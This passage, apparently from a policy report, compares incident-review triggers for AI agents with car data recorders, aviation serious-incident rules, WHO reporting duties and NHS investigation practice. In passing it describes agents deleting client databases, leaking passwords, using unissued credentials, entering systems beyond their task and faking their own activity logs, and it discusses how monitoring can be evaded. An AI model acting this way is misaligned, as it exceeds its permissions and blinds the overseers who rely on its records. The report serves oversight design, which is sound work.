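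The 2024 rule therefore requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, or 200 readings of each measurement, where the old rule required about ten. Manufacturers objected that the extra data would require more memory and larger capacitors. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives them until 1 September 2028 to bring a quarter of their new vehicles into compliance, and until 1 September 2031 to do so for all of them. Small manufacturers have longer. The rule sets standards for recorders but doesn't require cars to have one. However, NHTSA estimated that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had a compliant recorder.

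An AI company that deletes its logs after 30 days already has something like the recorder's temporary memory, and a preservation hold would be like the copy in permanent memory. But a car's trigger works within a fraction of a second, whereas a company may take weeks to notice that an agent has corrupted its data. The cause may be even older, such as a false entry that an attacker planted in the agent's memory months earlier. Regulators could borrow the Virginia Tech method by measuring, for past agent incidents, how much time passed between the first relevant step and the discovery of the damage. They could then set a retention period that covers most cases.

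### What towing misses

A car can kill a pedestrian and remain fit to drive. Its data recorder may also miss the collision. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses about 2.4 km/h from the impact, far less than the 8 km/h loss needed for the recorder to save the data.

For years the national crash sample had the same gap. In 2024 NHTSA added crashes that killed or visibly injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a motor vehicle, whether or not a vehicle was towed. There were an estimated 91,721 such crashes that year, and NHTSA's totals imply that about 90% of them involved no towed passenger vehicle. The addition enlarged the pool of eligible crashes by only about 3%, but 19.3% of the people outside vehicles had serious or worse injuries, compared with 1.5% of the occupants of towed vehicles. NHTSA added motorcycle crashes in 2025.

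The other rules cover this gap in similar ways. The trucking definition includes any death and any injury that needs immediate medical treatment away from the scene. The General Order lists deaths, hospital trips and struck road users separately from towing.

A tow-away rule misses few of the crashes that kill or seriously injure people inside vehicles. Dutt and Reinfurt found that a tow-away sample excluded 1.5% of fatal crashes and 4.6% of fatal and serious crashes combined. They graded severity by vehicle, so these figures probably leave out most pedestrians. The sample was less representative of crashes as a whole, because it overrepresented rural roads, frontal impacts and cars that had left the road.

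It also gave consistently lower estimates of how many people wore seat belts and how well the belts worked. A similar bias could affect research on agents. If investigators studied only incidents that ended in a restored database, they would see few cases in which a permission check or an alert employee had limited the damage, and they might conclude that such safeguards achieve little.

Small crashes also contain information about larger ones. FHWA's *A Review of the Impacts of the Towaway Reporting Threshold* describes an exercise in which 12 road engineers in North Carolina each received seven pairs of diagrams of dangerous sites. One diagram in each pair showed every reported crash, and the other showed only those with a towed vehicle or an injury. The engineers marked 247 crash patterns on the full diagrams and 160 on the reduced ones. The number they considered both serious and correctable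 fell from 126 to 75. On the reduced diagrams, they missed many patterns of turning and sideswipe crashes, which tend to leave cars drivable.

The exercise was small and could not show whether the extra patterns would have led to safer roads. FHWA acknowledges that minor crashes might be noise that distracts engineers from the deadly ones, but it recommends that states keep collecting data on them, more cheaply, because they can reveal a dangerous site before someone dies there. A proxy trigger for agents would likewise miss a small error repeated at many companies if no single instance needed a restore.

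### Candidate equivalents for agents

The candidate triggers below are hypothetical, based on an analogy with towing. We can only guess how closely each one tracks severity until someone measures it.

| Candidate trigger | Who observes it | Is there an outside record? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone restores data from a backup | The deployer's technical staff, and the backup provider if there is one | Yes, if another company hosts the backup | Copied or stolen data; data with no backup; false entries that nobody notices |
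| Someone revokes a password or access key early | The deployer's security staff and the service that issued it | Usually, in that service's own logs | Harm that the agent does with access it was meant to have |
| Someone reverses a payment | The payer, the recipient and the bank or card network | Yes | Transfers that cannot be reversed, including most in cryptocurrency; harm that involves no payment |
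| A person makes an emergency stop | The user or operator | Only if the agent runs on another company's platform | Runs that nobody is watching; damage that takes seconds |
| An outside service blocks the agent | The outside service | Yes | Damage inside the deployer's own systems; intrusions that the service does not detect |

A reversed payment probably resembles towing most closely, because the record comes from a bank that had no part in the agent's work. A restore from backup is nearly as good when another company hosts the backup. An emergency stop may leave no record outside the deployer, but it can come before the agent has done any damage.

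All five events also happen for ordinary reasons. Companies restore backups to test them, replace passwords on a schedule and refund customers every day. People stop agents that are merely slow, and websites block a lot of harmless automated traffic. A usable rule would have to connect the event to an agent, and it could do so with a time window like the General Order's 30 seconds. For example, a restore might count only if an agent had been able to change the affected data during the previous seven days. Nobody would have to prove that the agent caused the loss. However, seven days is arbitrary, and nearly every restore would qualify at a company that gives agents access to most of its systems.

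The German broker whose agent deleted 120,000 client records would know that such a rule applied as soon as it began restoring them. It would not have to decide whether the records were property or which fundamental right the agent had infringed. If the agent had instead made three smaller deletions, each restore would trigger the rule, and no one would have to add up the losses. But if the agent had only leaked an administrator's password, there would be nothing to restore. A rule about revoked credentials would apply instead, once someone noticed the leak and cancelled the password.

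A rule that counted successful restores would not cover the worst deletions, because a company can restore only the data it has backed up. Similarly, a rule that counted reversed payments would not cover money that no bank can recover. The tow-away rule does not have this weakness, because a car damaged beyond repair still needs a tow truck. The rule for AI agents could also count failed recovery attempts, although an outside company is less likely to have a record of those.

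Like a car that injures a pedestrian, an agent may harm an outsider, damaging someone else's systems while it finishes its task and leaves the deployer's intact. The deployer then has nothing to restore, and the victim may not know which company's agent was responsible. Treating a block by an outside service as a trigger would catch some of these cases. The General Order's treatment of notice suggests also counting a credible complaint from an outsider, even before the company has verified it.

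A stricter version would copy the order's rule on vulnerable road users, which applies even when a car knocks down a cyclist without hurting them. For agents, it would cover any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system, even if the agent changed nothing there. The test would then depend on the agent's conduct, and someone would have to decide what the agent had permission to do, which is harder than checking whether a vehicle was towed.

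## Dangerous conduct as the trigger, even without harm

A rule that covers every unauthorised entry is a conduct trigger, which treats an act as dangerous even when it happens to end well.

Suppose two companies give the same agent the same vague instruction, and it deletes the customer database at both. One company restores everything within hours, but the other finds that its backups stopped working a month ago. A trigger based on harm would probably require a review only at the second company, although the agent made the same mistake at both. If the first deletion happened a week earlier, reviewing it might have prevented the second.

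### Why not wait for harm

Similarly, international aviation rules define a "serious incident" as one in which an accident nearly happened. According to a note to the definition, reproduced in a presentation by Godley (2020), the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

Harmless events also tend to be far more common than harmful ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether agents' mistakes follow the same pattern. If they do, investigators who wait for major harm will learn from fewer than one mistake in a hundred.

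Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that harm may occur where the developer cannot see it. The victims know about the damage but not about the event that led to it, so if harm is the trigger for reporting, both sides may be unaware that a report is due.

The argument about delay comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher showed that when an action might do irreversible damage and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the option to act differently after learning more has value. Gomez and colleagues apply this to AI incidents using D, the share of the change that nobody can undo. Since D is rarely known at the start, they base the first decision on the highest value consistent with the first report.

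If the German broker whose agent deleted 120,000 client records had recovered all but 3,000 of them, D for the records would be 3,000 divided by 120,000, or 0.025. On the first night, before anyone had tested the backup, its ceiling would have been 1. A rule that waits for the final figure treats the event as minor when intervention could help most.

### Three conditions for acting before harm

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, a more drastic step than reviewing one company's logs. The framework allows escalation before anyone has confirmed harm only if time is short, severe and possibly irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

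An attacker could use the broker's leaked administrator password within minutes, and a report filed after the first theft of client data would come too late to stop that theft.

Immediate danger alone is not enough to trigger a full escalation under the framework by Gomez and colleagues. They applied it to an incident at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on an account. The danger was immediate, but a company can cancel tokens, so severe and irreversible harm was less likely. The result was an alert, which shares information or offers help.

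The broker's actual deletion fails the visibility condition because the broker could see both the deletion and the loss, so an authority could rely on the broker to connect the two. Theft of a model's weights meets the condition. Gomez and Machado (2026) warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that, under a rule requiring confirmed harm, such a theft will usually come to light only after it is too late to intervene.

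Few events meet all three conditions, and the framework lists only three that call for immediate escalation:

- a model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that would add significantly to the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained;
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

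The wording about shutdown is useful because it does not require proof that the developer has lost control. But someone still has to decide what counts as "expert-level" or "significant". Most misconduct by agents would be far less serious than what this list describes. It may still deserve a forensic review, which can reasonably have a lower bar than an international alert because it disturbs fewer people.

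### The diseases that countries must always report

Gomez and colleagues consider the International Health Regulations the clearest precedent for their list. The World Health Organization (WHO) administers these rules, which bind 196 countries. Annex 2 names four diseases that a country must always report:

- smallpox;
- polio caused by a wild-type virus;
- human influenza caused by a new subtype;
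- severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).

A single case triggers the duty, which a WHO briefing says applies "irrespective of the context in which it occurs". The country does not have to show that the disease is spreading or that anyone has died.

The list can be this short because Annex 2 requires countries to assess other events that might be of international concern. They must always assess cholera, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* lists four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. Otherwise, it reassesses the event when more information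 arrives.

Amendments adopted in 2024 kept the same four diseases, but the revised text from WHO adds clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause to the events that need assessment. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, this version has applied to 182 of the 196 countries since September 2025.

WHO's *Influenza at the human-animal interface summary and assessment* (2026) shows the list in use. A child in Bangladesh fell ill with H5 avian influenza on 21 January 2026 and died on 1 February. Bangladesh notified WHO on 9 February, and would have had to do so even if the child had recovered. But the rule applies to confirmed cases, so an automatic trigger of this kind has to wait for a test result. In this case, 11 days passed between the hospital's taking a swab and the notification.

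Two features of the list would be hard to copy for agents. A laboratory can identify each disease, and these infections are so rare in people that a single case is alarming. Smallpox, for example, no longer occurs naturally. An agent trying the wrong password is far less unusual, so an equivalent list should contain only acts that ordinary work almost never involves.

### Aviation's serious incident

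WHO's list requires countries to notify. Aviation rules go further and require an investigation after a "serious incident", a term that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines in Annex 13 to its founding convention. ICAO's *Identification of serious incidents* gives the definition as an incident involving "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an ...". For a crewed aircraft, the event must happen after the first person boards to fly and before the last person leaves. The EU AI Act, by contrast, uses "serious incident" for events that have already caused harm.

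The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) generally requires an investigation of serious incidents as well as accidents. Its examples of serious incidents include a flight that narrowly avoids hitting the ground while under control, and a near collision in which the crew had to take avoiding action or should have done so. The list is guidance and is not exhaustive.

Someone must therefore judge what "a high probability" means. Hong Kong's Transport and Logistics Bureau has published guidance that splits this judgment into two questions: what is the most credible way the event could have developed, and how effective were the remaining defences, such as crew training, cockpit alerts or backup systems? An event is a serious incident only if the credible outcome was an accident and the remaining defences were limited. Even an event on the list of examples may not qualify if effective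 defences remained.

The same questions apply to agents. Suppose an agent sends a command to erase a customer database, and the command fails because the agent misspelled the database's name. The credible outcome was the loss of the data. If the company had a tested backup, an effective defence remained and the event was minor. If only the spelling mistake prevented the loss, the event was serious, even though customers would have noticed nothing.

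Loose definitions have caused problems in aviation. Godley reports that ICAO recognised that countries were investigating fewer serious incidents than expected. In 2022 Australia told ICAO that classification is in practice left to each country's discretion, and that the mix of investigation reports ICAO holds suggests too few serious incidents are investigated. A company classifying its own agent's conduct would have more reason to choose the milder label than these national authorities, which have no product to defend.

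### Four candidate triggers for agents

Wei and Heim note that a reporting threshold can depend on a system's behaviour or a breach of procedure, as well as on the outcome, but leave open which approach suits AI. The four triggers below are hypothetical.

| What the agent did | Log fields that would show it | Where judgment comes back in |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a system outside its task | The task and standing instructions; the address and result of each tool call | Whether a loosely worded task covered that system |
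| Used a credential that nobody had issued to it | The credential behind each tool call, compared with a register of those issued | Whether a user who shared a folder also meant the agent to use the passwords in it |
| Deleted data irreversibly without approval | The command; the state of the data before and after; the time and scope of any approval | Whether the data was recoverable; whether "tidy this up" amounted to approval |
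| Interfered with its own logging | Changes to log files and settings; mismatches with a copy the agent cannot alter | Whether deleting old logs to free disk space counts |

EU law prescribes few of these fields, so a conduct trigger would need its own logging standard.

The credential test requires the least judgment, because a program can compare the two lists. It works only if the agent has its own identity, because when an agent acts through a user's login, the records may look as if the user did everything.

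Unauthorised entry is harder to define. A company could list the permitted systems before each run, but an agent doing research on the web may visit hundreds of sites that nobody could name in advance. The rule could instead cover only systems that require a login or otherwise keep the public out.

The German broker restored its records, so a rule that requires review only when deleted data proves unrecoverable would not apply, and luck would again decide whether anyone reviewed the event. A better test would be whether someone had confirmed a working backup before the agent ran the command. However, Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents may run across several systems whose clocks disagree, which could make it hard to prove that an approval came before the deletion.

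Interference with logging is probably the closest counterpart to smallpox, since an agent rarely has a good reason to alter the record of its own actions. Such interference also damages the evidence that would reveal it. The agents in the July 2026 hack faked parts of their activity logs, which is why a separate copy of the logs matters.

None of the four triggers would cover the leaked administrator's password, because the agent that copied it to an outside server had neither entered another system nor used the password. A fifth trigger could cover sending secrets outside the company, but any short list will omit something its drafters did not foresee.

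*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) bases reporting on developers' own claims rather than a fixed list. Developers would write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deployment. If they discovered an event that weakened a claim in the case, they would have to report it within 24 hours. For example, a developer that claimed its agent could not use accounts without permission would have to report even a single counterexample. Developers could reduce what they have to report by claiming less, unless the government can reject a weak case.

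### Intent, reasoning text and harmless errors

People usually judge deliberate trespass differently from accidental entry, but a log may not show which one an agent's unauthorised entry resembles. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that an action can originate in the user's prompt or in the agent's reasoning, and that outside data can heavily influence it. An unauthorised entry might therefore result from a careless instruction, a command planted by an attacker or the model's own choice of method. California's clause on deceiving the developer has the same problem.

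A trigger can leave out intent. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible dimensions for their framework and rejected intent because a decision to escalate does not need it and it is "rarely determinable at triage". They note that countries must report an outbreak to WHO whether it is natural or deliberate. The same approach seems right for agents, since the purpose of a forensic review is to establish why the agent acted, and it makes little sense to require that answer before the review begins.

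An agent's reasoning text is also weak evidence, because models often fail to mention what shaped their answers, and writing "I have permission to use this account" doesn't prove that the agent has it. All four triggers can be based on recorded actions instead. An agent that planned sabotage in its reasoning but never carried it out could then trigger no review. A regulator who wanted to catch that case would have to accept much weaker evidence.

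The objection about harmless errors is harder to answer. Agents try expired passwords, open the wrong folder and delete temporary files, and a broadly worded trigger would cover much of this behavior. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can flood a reporting system with reports of doubtful use. One remedy is to count only acts that succeed, which would remove many false alarms.

A rule can also be worded too narrowly. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to disclose a breach, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Similarly, a rule that covered only successful entry would exclude an agent that tried ten thousand passwords and failed each time.

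WHO's structure offers a compromise between the two. A review could start automatically when an agent tampers with logs or enters a system using a credential it was not issued, since both are fairly easy to check and should be rare. Doubtful deletions, repeated failed logins and system access under a vague task could go to an assessment like Hong Kong's two questions. Given aviation's experience with discretion, someone outside the company should be able to check the answers.

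A conduct trigger works only if somebody notices the conduct. A customer will complain about missing money or an unexpected towing bill, but an agent's use of the wrong password may stay in a log that nobody reads. Sidhu and colleagues describe the layers of automated monitoring that AI providers use: fast filters on inputs and outputs, slower checks on flagged interactions, and periodic reviews of combined logs. People still have to sort through the alerts, and the deployer may hold the register of credentials while the developer runs the monitors. A rule with a conduct trigger would therefore need to make someone responsible for checking, because otherwise a company could avoid reviews by never checking its logs.

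## Reporting widely and letting investigators choose

Under the fourth position, companies and anyone else who notices a problem would report a wide range of events involving AI agents, and investigators would decide which ones deserve a full review. Harm, proxy and conduct triggers, by contrast, determine in advance which events must lead to a review.

### Problems with any fixed line

A severity threshold works only if someone knows how severe an event was, and early reports can be badly incomplete. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over, failed to detect her underneath and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's crash report left out the dragging, as Bauranov recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*. Running over a pedestrian would meet most thresholds even without the dragging, but a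 company whose AI agent has deleted some files may not know for days whether they were test data or client records.

Severity also depends partly on luck, as with the two deleted databases. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo robotaxi hooked a metal barrier, tried to pull over and scraped five parked vehicles. A severity threshold would treat the two crashes very differently, although both cars kept moving after a collision when they should have stopped.

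A fixed threshold can also make investigators spend time on events they already understand. Until 2023, England's National Health Service (NHS) required an investigation of every "serious incident". In *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 staff about this rule at six NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. One interviewee's trust had reported 44 serious pressure ulcers in a year. Each needed its own report, and the same five or six causes often came up. Another interviewee said that the rules could miss subtler patterns, such as a spike of 30 falls on one ward in a month.

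*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* found a similar concern among health workers in Australia and other countries, who worried that in-depth reviews of serious harm took most of the available resources and left too little for near misses. If 44 companies lost data because the same agent misread the same command, the first few reviews would probably explain the other losses. A new rule would solve only part of this problem, because staff in the English trusts also lacked the time to carry out what earlier reports had recommended.

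### Three channels for reports

The best-known proposal for wide reporting of AI incidents comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, would combine three channels, all leading to a body outside the company:

- mandatory reporting, in which companies must report "covered incidents" or face legal consequences;
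- voluntary reporting, in which companies and individuals can report events that the mandatory rules leave out;
- citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report harm they have experienced or discovered.

If the German broker's agent deleted client records, the broker would report it through the mandatory channel. An employee who saw the agent send a password to an outside server might use the voluntary one, and a client who noticed a strange login could use the citizen channel. Investigators who received all three reports might find a connection that none of these people could see.

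Dixon and Frase doubt that voluntary reporting is enough by itself. New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state. Part of this gap probably exists because the Joint Commission asked only about deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. Even so, a more than sixtyfold difference suggests that hospitals report much less when they have a choice.

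Dixon and Frase do not define a "covered incident" in their proposal. Their general description of an AI incident requires that somebody was harmed, so the mandatory channel would include near misses only if lawmakers added them. Bauranov would add them for robotaxis by extending NHTSA's crash-reporting order to events such as emergency braking, failing sensors and remote takeovers by a human operator.

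Dixon and Frase also want an independent board to find the root causes of "significant" incidents, another term they leave to be defined later. Their plan therefore still has a threshold for investigation. Lawmakers could define "significant" by the amount of harm, but the board would then have the same difficulties as any other body with a fixed threshold. Lawmakers could instead let the board's investigators decide which incidents are significant.

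### How transport investigators choose

Federal regulations require the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, to investigate aviation accidents. They also require it to investigate any transport accident that it judges to be catastrophic or to involve recurring problems, which gives it some discretion over what to investigate. A minor accident can qualify if similar ones keep happening.

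In aviation, much of the choice is about how thoroughly to investigate. The scope of an investigation depends on the nature of the accident, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. For its largest investigations, the agency sends a team to the scene, forms several expert groups and may debate the findings at a public meeting, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Classification*. Class 4 investigations, at the other end of the scale, cover only the actions and conditions directly related to a simple accident and produce a report within six months, according to *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide from NAAA, a trade association for agricultural pilots. Bauranov writes that the NTSB has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967, or roughly 2,600 a year, which it could hardly have done if each one had needed a large team.

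The chance to learn something new can also be a reason to investigate. The NTSB's highway office investigates crashes that involve new safety issues or technologies, such as automated vehicles, according to NTSB's *Office of Highway Safety*. Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) uses its *Policy on Occurrence Classification* to sort events into six classes by importance, complexity and potential to yield safety lessons. The class determines the level of effort, the type of report and the target date.

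An AI agency could copy this arrangement by briefly reviewing every reported event and doing a full forensic investigation of only a few. A familiar kind of deletion might need an hour's review of the tool log. An agent's unexplained attempt to edit its own log might justify a full investigation even if the attempt failed.

### Why the NHS dropped its threshold

The NHS has gone further than the transport agencies by letting the organisations where incidents happen choose what to investigate. Its old Serious Incident Framework, from 2010, took almost two pages to define a serious incident, mainly by outcomes such as avoidable death, avoidable injury and abuse. Trusts had 60 working days to complete most investigations, and staff told Mesinioti and colleagues that meeting the deadline often mattered more than learning anything.

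The UK's Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament that the old framework for patient safety incidents was not improving safety enough. NHS England published a replacement, the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, in August 2022 and made it compulsory for trusts from autumn 2023, according to Couto and Welch (2026), in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*. The new framework criticises repeated responses to incidents prompted by "subjective thresholds and definitions of harm" when there is little left to learn.

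Under the new framework, each organisation studies its own pattern of incidents, existing improvement work and resources. It then publishes a plan for responding to different kinds of incident. It may investigate a single event whose causes it does not understand, or look for themes across earlier reviews. If the organisation and its integrated care board, the regional body that oversees it, are satisfied that they are managing a known risk, the organisation can simply record a new incident and talk to the people affected.

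A few fixed triggers remain. Trusts must investigate deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care, and NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) lists other events that require a particular response. The framework excludes assigning blame and determining the cause of death, and leaves those tasks to employers, professional regulators, the police and coroners. A forensic review of an AI agent may have to cover both prevention and liability, since investigators could use the same logs to work out how to prevent a repeat and who should pay for the damage.

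### What happened after the change

The most direct comparison comes from one large mental health trust. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares the 12 months from January 2022, under the old rules, with the 12 months from January 2024. The trust completed 28 in-depth investigations in the first period and seven in the second. The researchers compared the seven later reports with seven drawn at random from the earlier 28, scoring each report from 0 to 2 on eight questions about its quality.

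| Measure | Old framework | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth investigations in 12 months | 28 | 7 |
| Average quality score, out of 2 | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Recommendations in the seven reports compared | 57 | 135 |
| Share of recommendations in the weakest category | 82% | 89% |

The new reports did much better at involving patients and families and at looking beyond individual mistakes. But most of their recommendations were still in the weakest category, measures such as training and revised policies that depend on people remembering to act differently.

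The sample is small, and the scoring tool favours the new approach because it was designed to assess that kind of investigation. The trust also changed how it selected cases and how it investigated them at the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects. It did not measure whether patients became safer.

The choice of cases is the most interesting result for AI. All seven investigations under the new framework concerned deaths, of which five were non-accidental and two were homicides. The older sample also included a medication error, a case of aggression and a patient's physical decline. National requirements may explain some of this, but removing the severity threshold at this trust did not lead to more investigation of minor events.

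The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems across the NHS and trains NHS staff, interviewed 18 of its own investigators and educators. HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* says NHS staff found the smaller number of investigations much more manageable. Many incidents that once led to an investigation now lead to an "after action review", which staff regard as quicker. However, organisations sometimes chose between the two on very little information. These accounts are second-hand, because HSSIB interviewed only its own staff.

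### Watching for an abnormal rise

A rise in the frequency of incidents could also trigger a review. In the ward with 30 falls, one fall may deserve no investigation, but a sudden increase probably does. Gomez and colleagues call this tolerance-based monitoring and propose it for "standing conditions", mild harms that continue across a large population without a clear beginning or end.

Gomez and colleagues' main example is psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered whenever such harm was present would be triggered all the time. They would instead act when the harm's rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally.

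The idea comes from banking. Financial firms compare their fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Common definitions have to come first. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation, regulators can compare operational losses only if banks sort them into the same categories.

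Gomez and colleagues propose three steps for AI:

1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential". The two overlap, but nobody can add them together.
2. Monitor the rates continuously. At present, developers publish occasional research findings.
3. Set tolerances. A company might have to report a spike above the baseline, a sustained rise over a set period, or a rate that crosses a fixed level for a particular harm.

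If developers set tolerances before anyone has agreed on the categories, each will in effect choose its own baseline.

Suppose a coding agent completes a million runs a week and normally deletes data without approval in 2 of every 100,000 runs, or about 20 times a week. If the deletions are independent of each other, chance alone will produce 34 or more in a week only about once in seven years, so a regulator could set the trigger at 34. If an update doubled the true rate, the trigger would have about an 85% chance of firing in the first week.

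At a company with 10,000 runs a week, the same rates would mean one deletion every five weeks before the update and two every five weeks afterwards. Nobody could quickly distinguish that increase from chance without combining data from many companies. Real deletions may come in clusters, because one faulty instruction can cause dozens, so the trigger would fire more often than calculated here.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines, and that private developers hold most of the data on how people use AI. A rate trigger also uses whatever was normal at the start as its baseline, so an agent that has always deleted too much would never exceed it. A single disastrous run might not change the rate at all.

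### Reviewing runs at random

Someone also has to measure the baseline, and incident reports are a poor way to do it. Dixon and Frase describe a US database of patient safety events that only 103 providers had joined, though the country has 6,129 hospitals. The agency that runs it warns that it "cannot be used to calculate the actual incidence or prevalence" of such events.

Random sampling avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone noticing or reporting an event. A regulator could select one run in 10,000 at random, require the company to keep the run's log, and have reviewers examine it whatever the outcome. The regulator would have to make the selection itself so that the company could not favor uneventful runs.

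If reviewers find a certain problem in *k* of *n* sampled runs, the estimated base rate is *k*/*n*. Twelve runs with unauthorised deletions out of 20,000 would give a rate of 0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.1%. If reviewers found none, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 3/*n*, which is about 1 in 6,700 for 20,000 runs.

Investigators can also use a sample to test the other reporting channels. If the company had reported only three of the twelve deletions in the sample, it would be catching or disclosing about a quarter of all such deletions. This estimate would be rough, but investigators could not get it by counting reports alone.

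The method is weak for rare disasters. Reviewers would need to examine about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that happens once in a million runs. They could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from agents with access to money or important systems, then adjusting the estimate to correct for the oversampling. Crash researchers similarly sample more heavily from severe crashes.

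Reviewing large samples is practical if software reads them first. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. It found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. Software will miss some problems and flag some harmless runs, so people would need to check some of its results. Long agent runs are also harder to review than most conversations.

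### Objections to discretion

Investigators who can choose their cases may favor those that attract publicity. InvestigateTV's *Fly By*, a report on NTSB records, found that the agency travels to only a small fraction of the accidents it investigates and left the on-scene work at about one in five fatal crashes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or others. Its officials consider, among other factors, whether the media will cover a crash and whether a celebrity was on board. An agency that investigates AI incidents might similarly pursue a break-in at a famous company and neglect the same fault at a hundred small ones.

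Public attention can also lead to useful reforms. Bauranov notes that grief over the football coach Knute Rockne's death in a 1931 plane crash forced the US government to publish all its accident reports for the first time. Publicity is more worrying when it alone determines which cases are investigated. Investigators could publish their criteria, as Canada's TSB does, and give a written reason when they decline to investigate a serious report. Reviewing a random sample of reports would also ensure that they saw some cases journalists had not heard of.

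The law can still fix most of what a company needs to know, including which events it must report, by when and in what form. Only the decision to investigate, which the company does not make, would remain uncertain. Companies may object that they cannot plan for a duty that depends on someone else's judgment, and the NHS's experience gives this objection some support. The charity Patient Safety Learning examined 13 organisations' response plans and found that their approaches varied despite using a common template. HSSIB heard that some staff, used to the old rules, no longer knew what to do.

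People harmed by an incident face a similar uncertainty. NHS staff have found it hard to explain to families why nobody will investigate what happened. The Response Study, a government-funded evaluation of the change that includes the interviews by Mesinioti and colleagues, warned from the start that the new policy might affect fairness. Some coroners also expect an investigation report for every death they examine, which pushes trusts back toward investigating cases their plans would leave out.

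The most serious risk is that the organisations under scrutiny will get to choose which incidents are investigated. *A new approach to patient safety incident response* (Fowler, 2022) praises the "freedom and discretion" that the NHS framework gives organisations. A public hospital may deserve that trust, but an AI company has a product to sell and may fear lawsuits. OpenAI, for example, largely set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face hack. For AI agents, discretion would therefore have to belong to investigators who do not work for the developer or deployer.

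Political pressure or a lack of staff can lead even an independent agency to stop investigating without breaking any rule. Bauranov reports that NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. If the law requires certain investigations, outsiders can at least see when the agency fails to carry them out. A short list of mandatory cases, like the deaths that NHS trusts must still investigate, would set a similar minimum for AI investigators, but it would also bring back a fixed threshold for the most serious events.

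## Separate thresholds for keeping logs and for investigating

Even investigators who can choose their cases can only use the records that still exist when they choose. The fifth position is therefore to set two or more thresholds. A minor warning sign would be enough to stop the deletion of an AI agent's logs, while a full investigation would need much stronger grounds.

### Why the thresholds should differ

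Logs are mostly text, which costs little to store. A log of a million words takes up about 6 megabytes and costs less than a cent a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. Copies of a database or a disk cost more, as does the staff time needed to collect records from several companies, but these costs are usually small compared with weeks of work by forensic experts. An investigation can also start later, as long as the records haven't been permanently deleted.

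A simple calculation shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose an investigation costs €20,000 and, if the event proves serious, its findings prevent €100,000 in later losses. Holding the logs costs €50. If *p* is the chance that the event is serious, then:

- investigating immediately is worthwhile if *p* × €100,000 exceeds €20,000, so *p* must be above 20%;
- holding the logs is worthwhile if *p* × (€100,000 − €20,000) exceeds €50, so *p* must be above 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600.

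The second result assumes that someone can later find out cheaply whether the event was serious. The figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds stays wide whenever holding logs costs far less than investigating. If an agent deletes some files and there is a 2% chance that they mattered, the company should hold the logs and wait. If the company finds the next day that the backup is empty, and the chance rises to 60%, an investigation becomes worthwhile and the logs still exist.

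With one threshold for both decisions, a regulator has to accept either lost evidence or a large number of pointless investigations.

### How nuclear regulators grade their response

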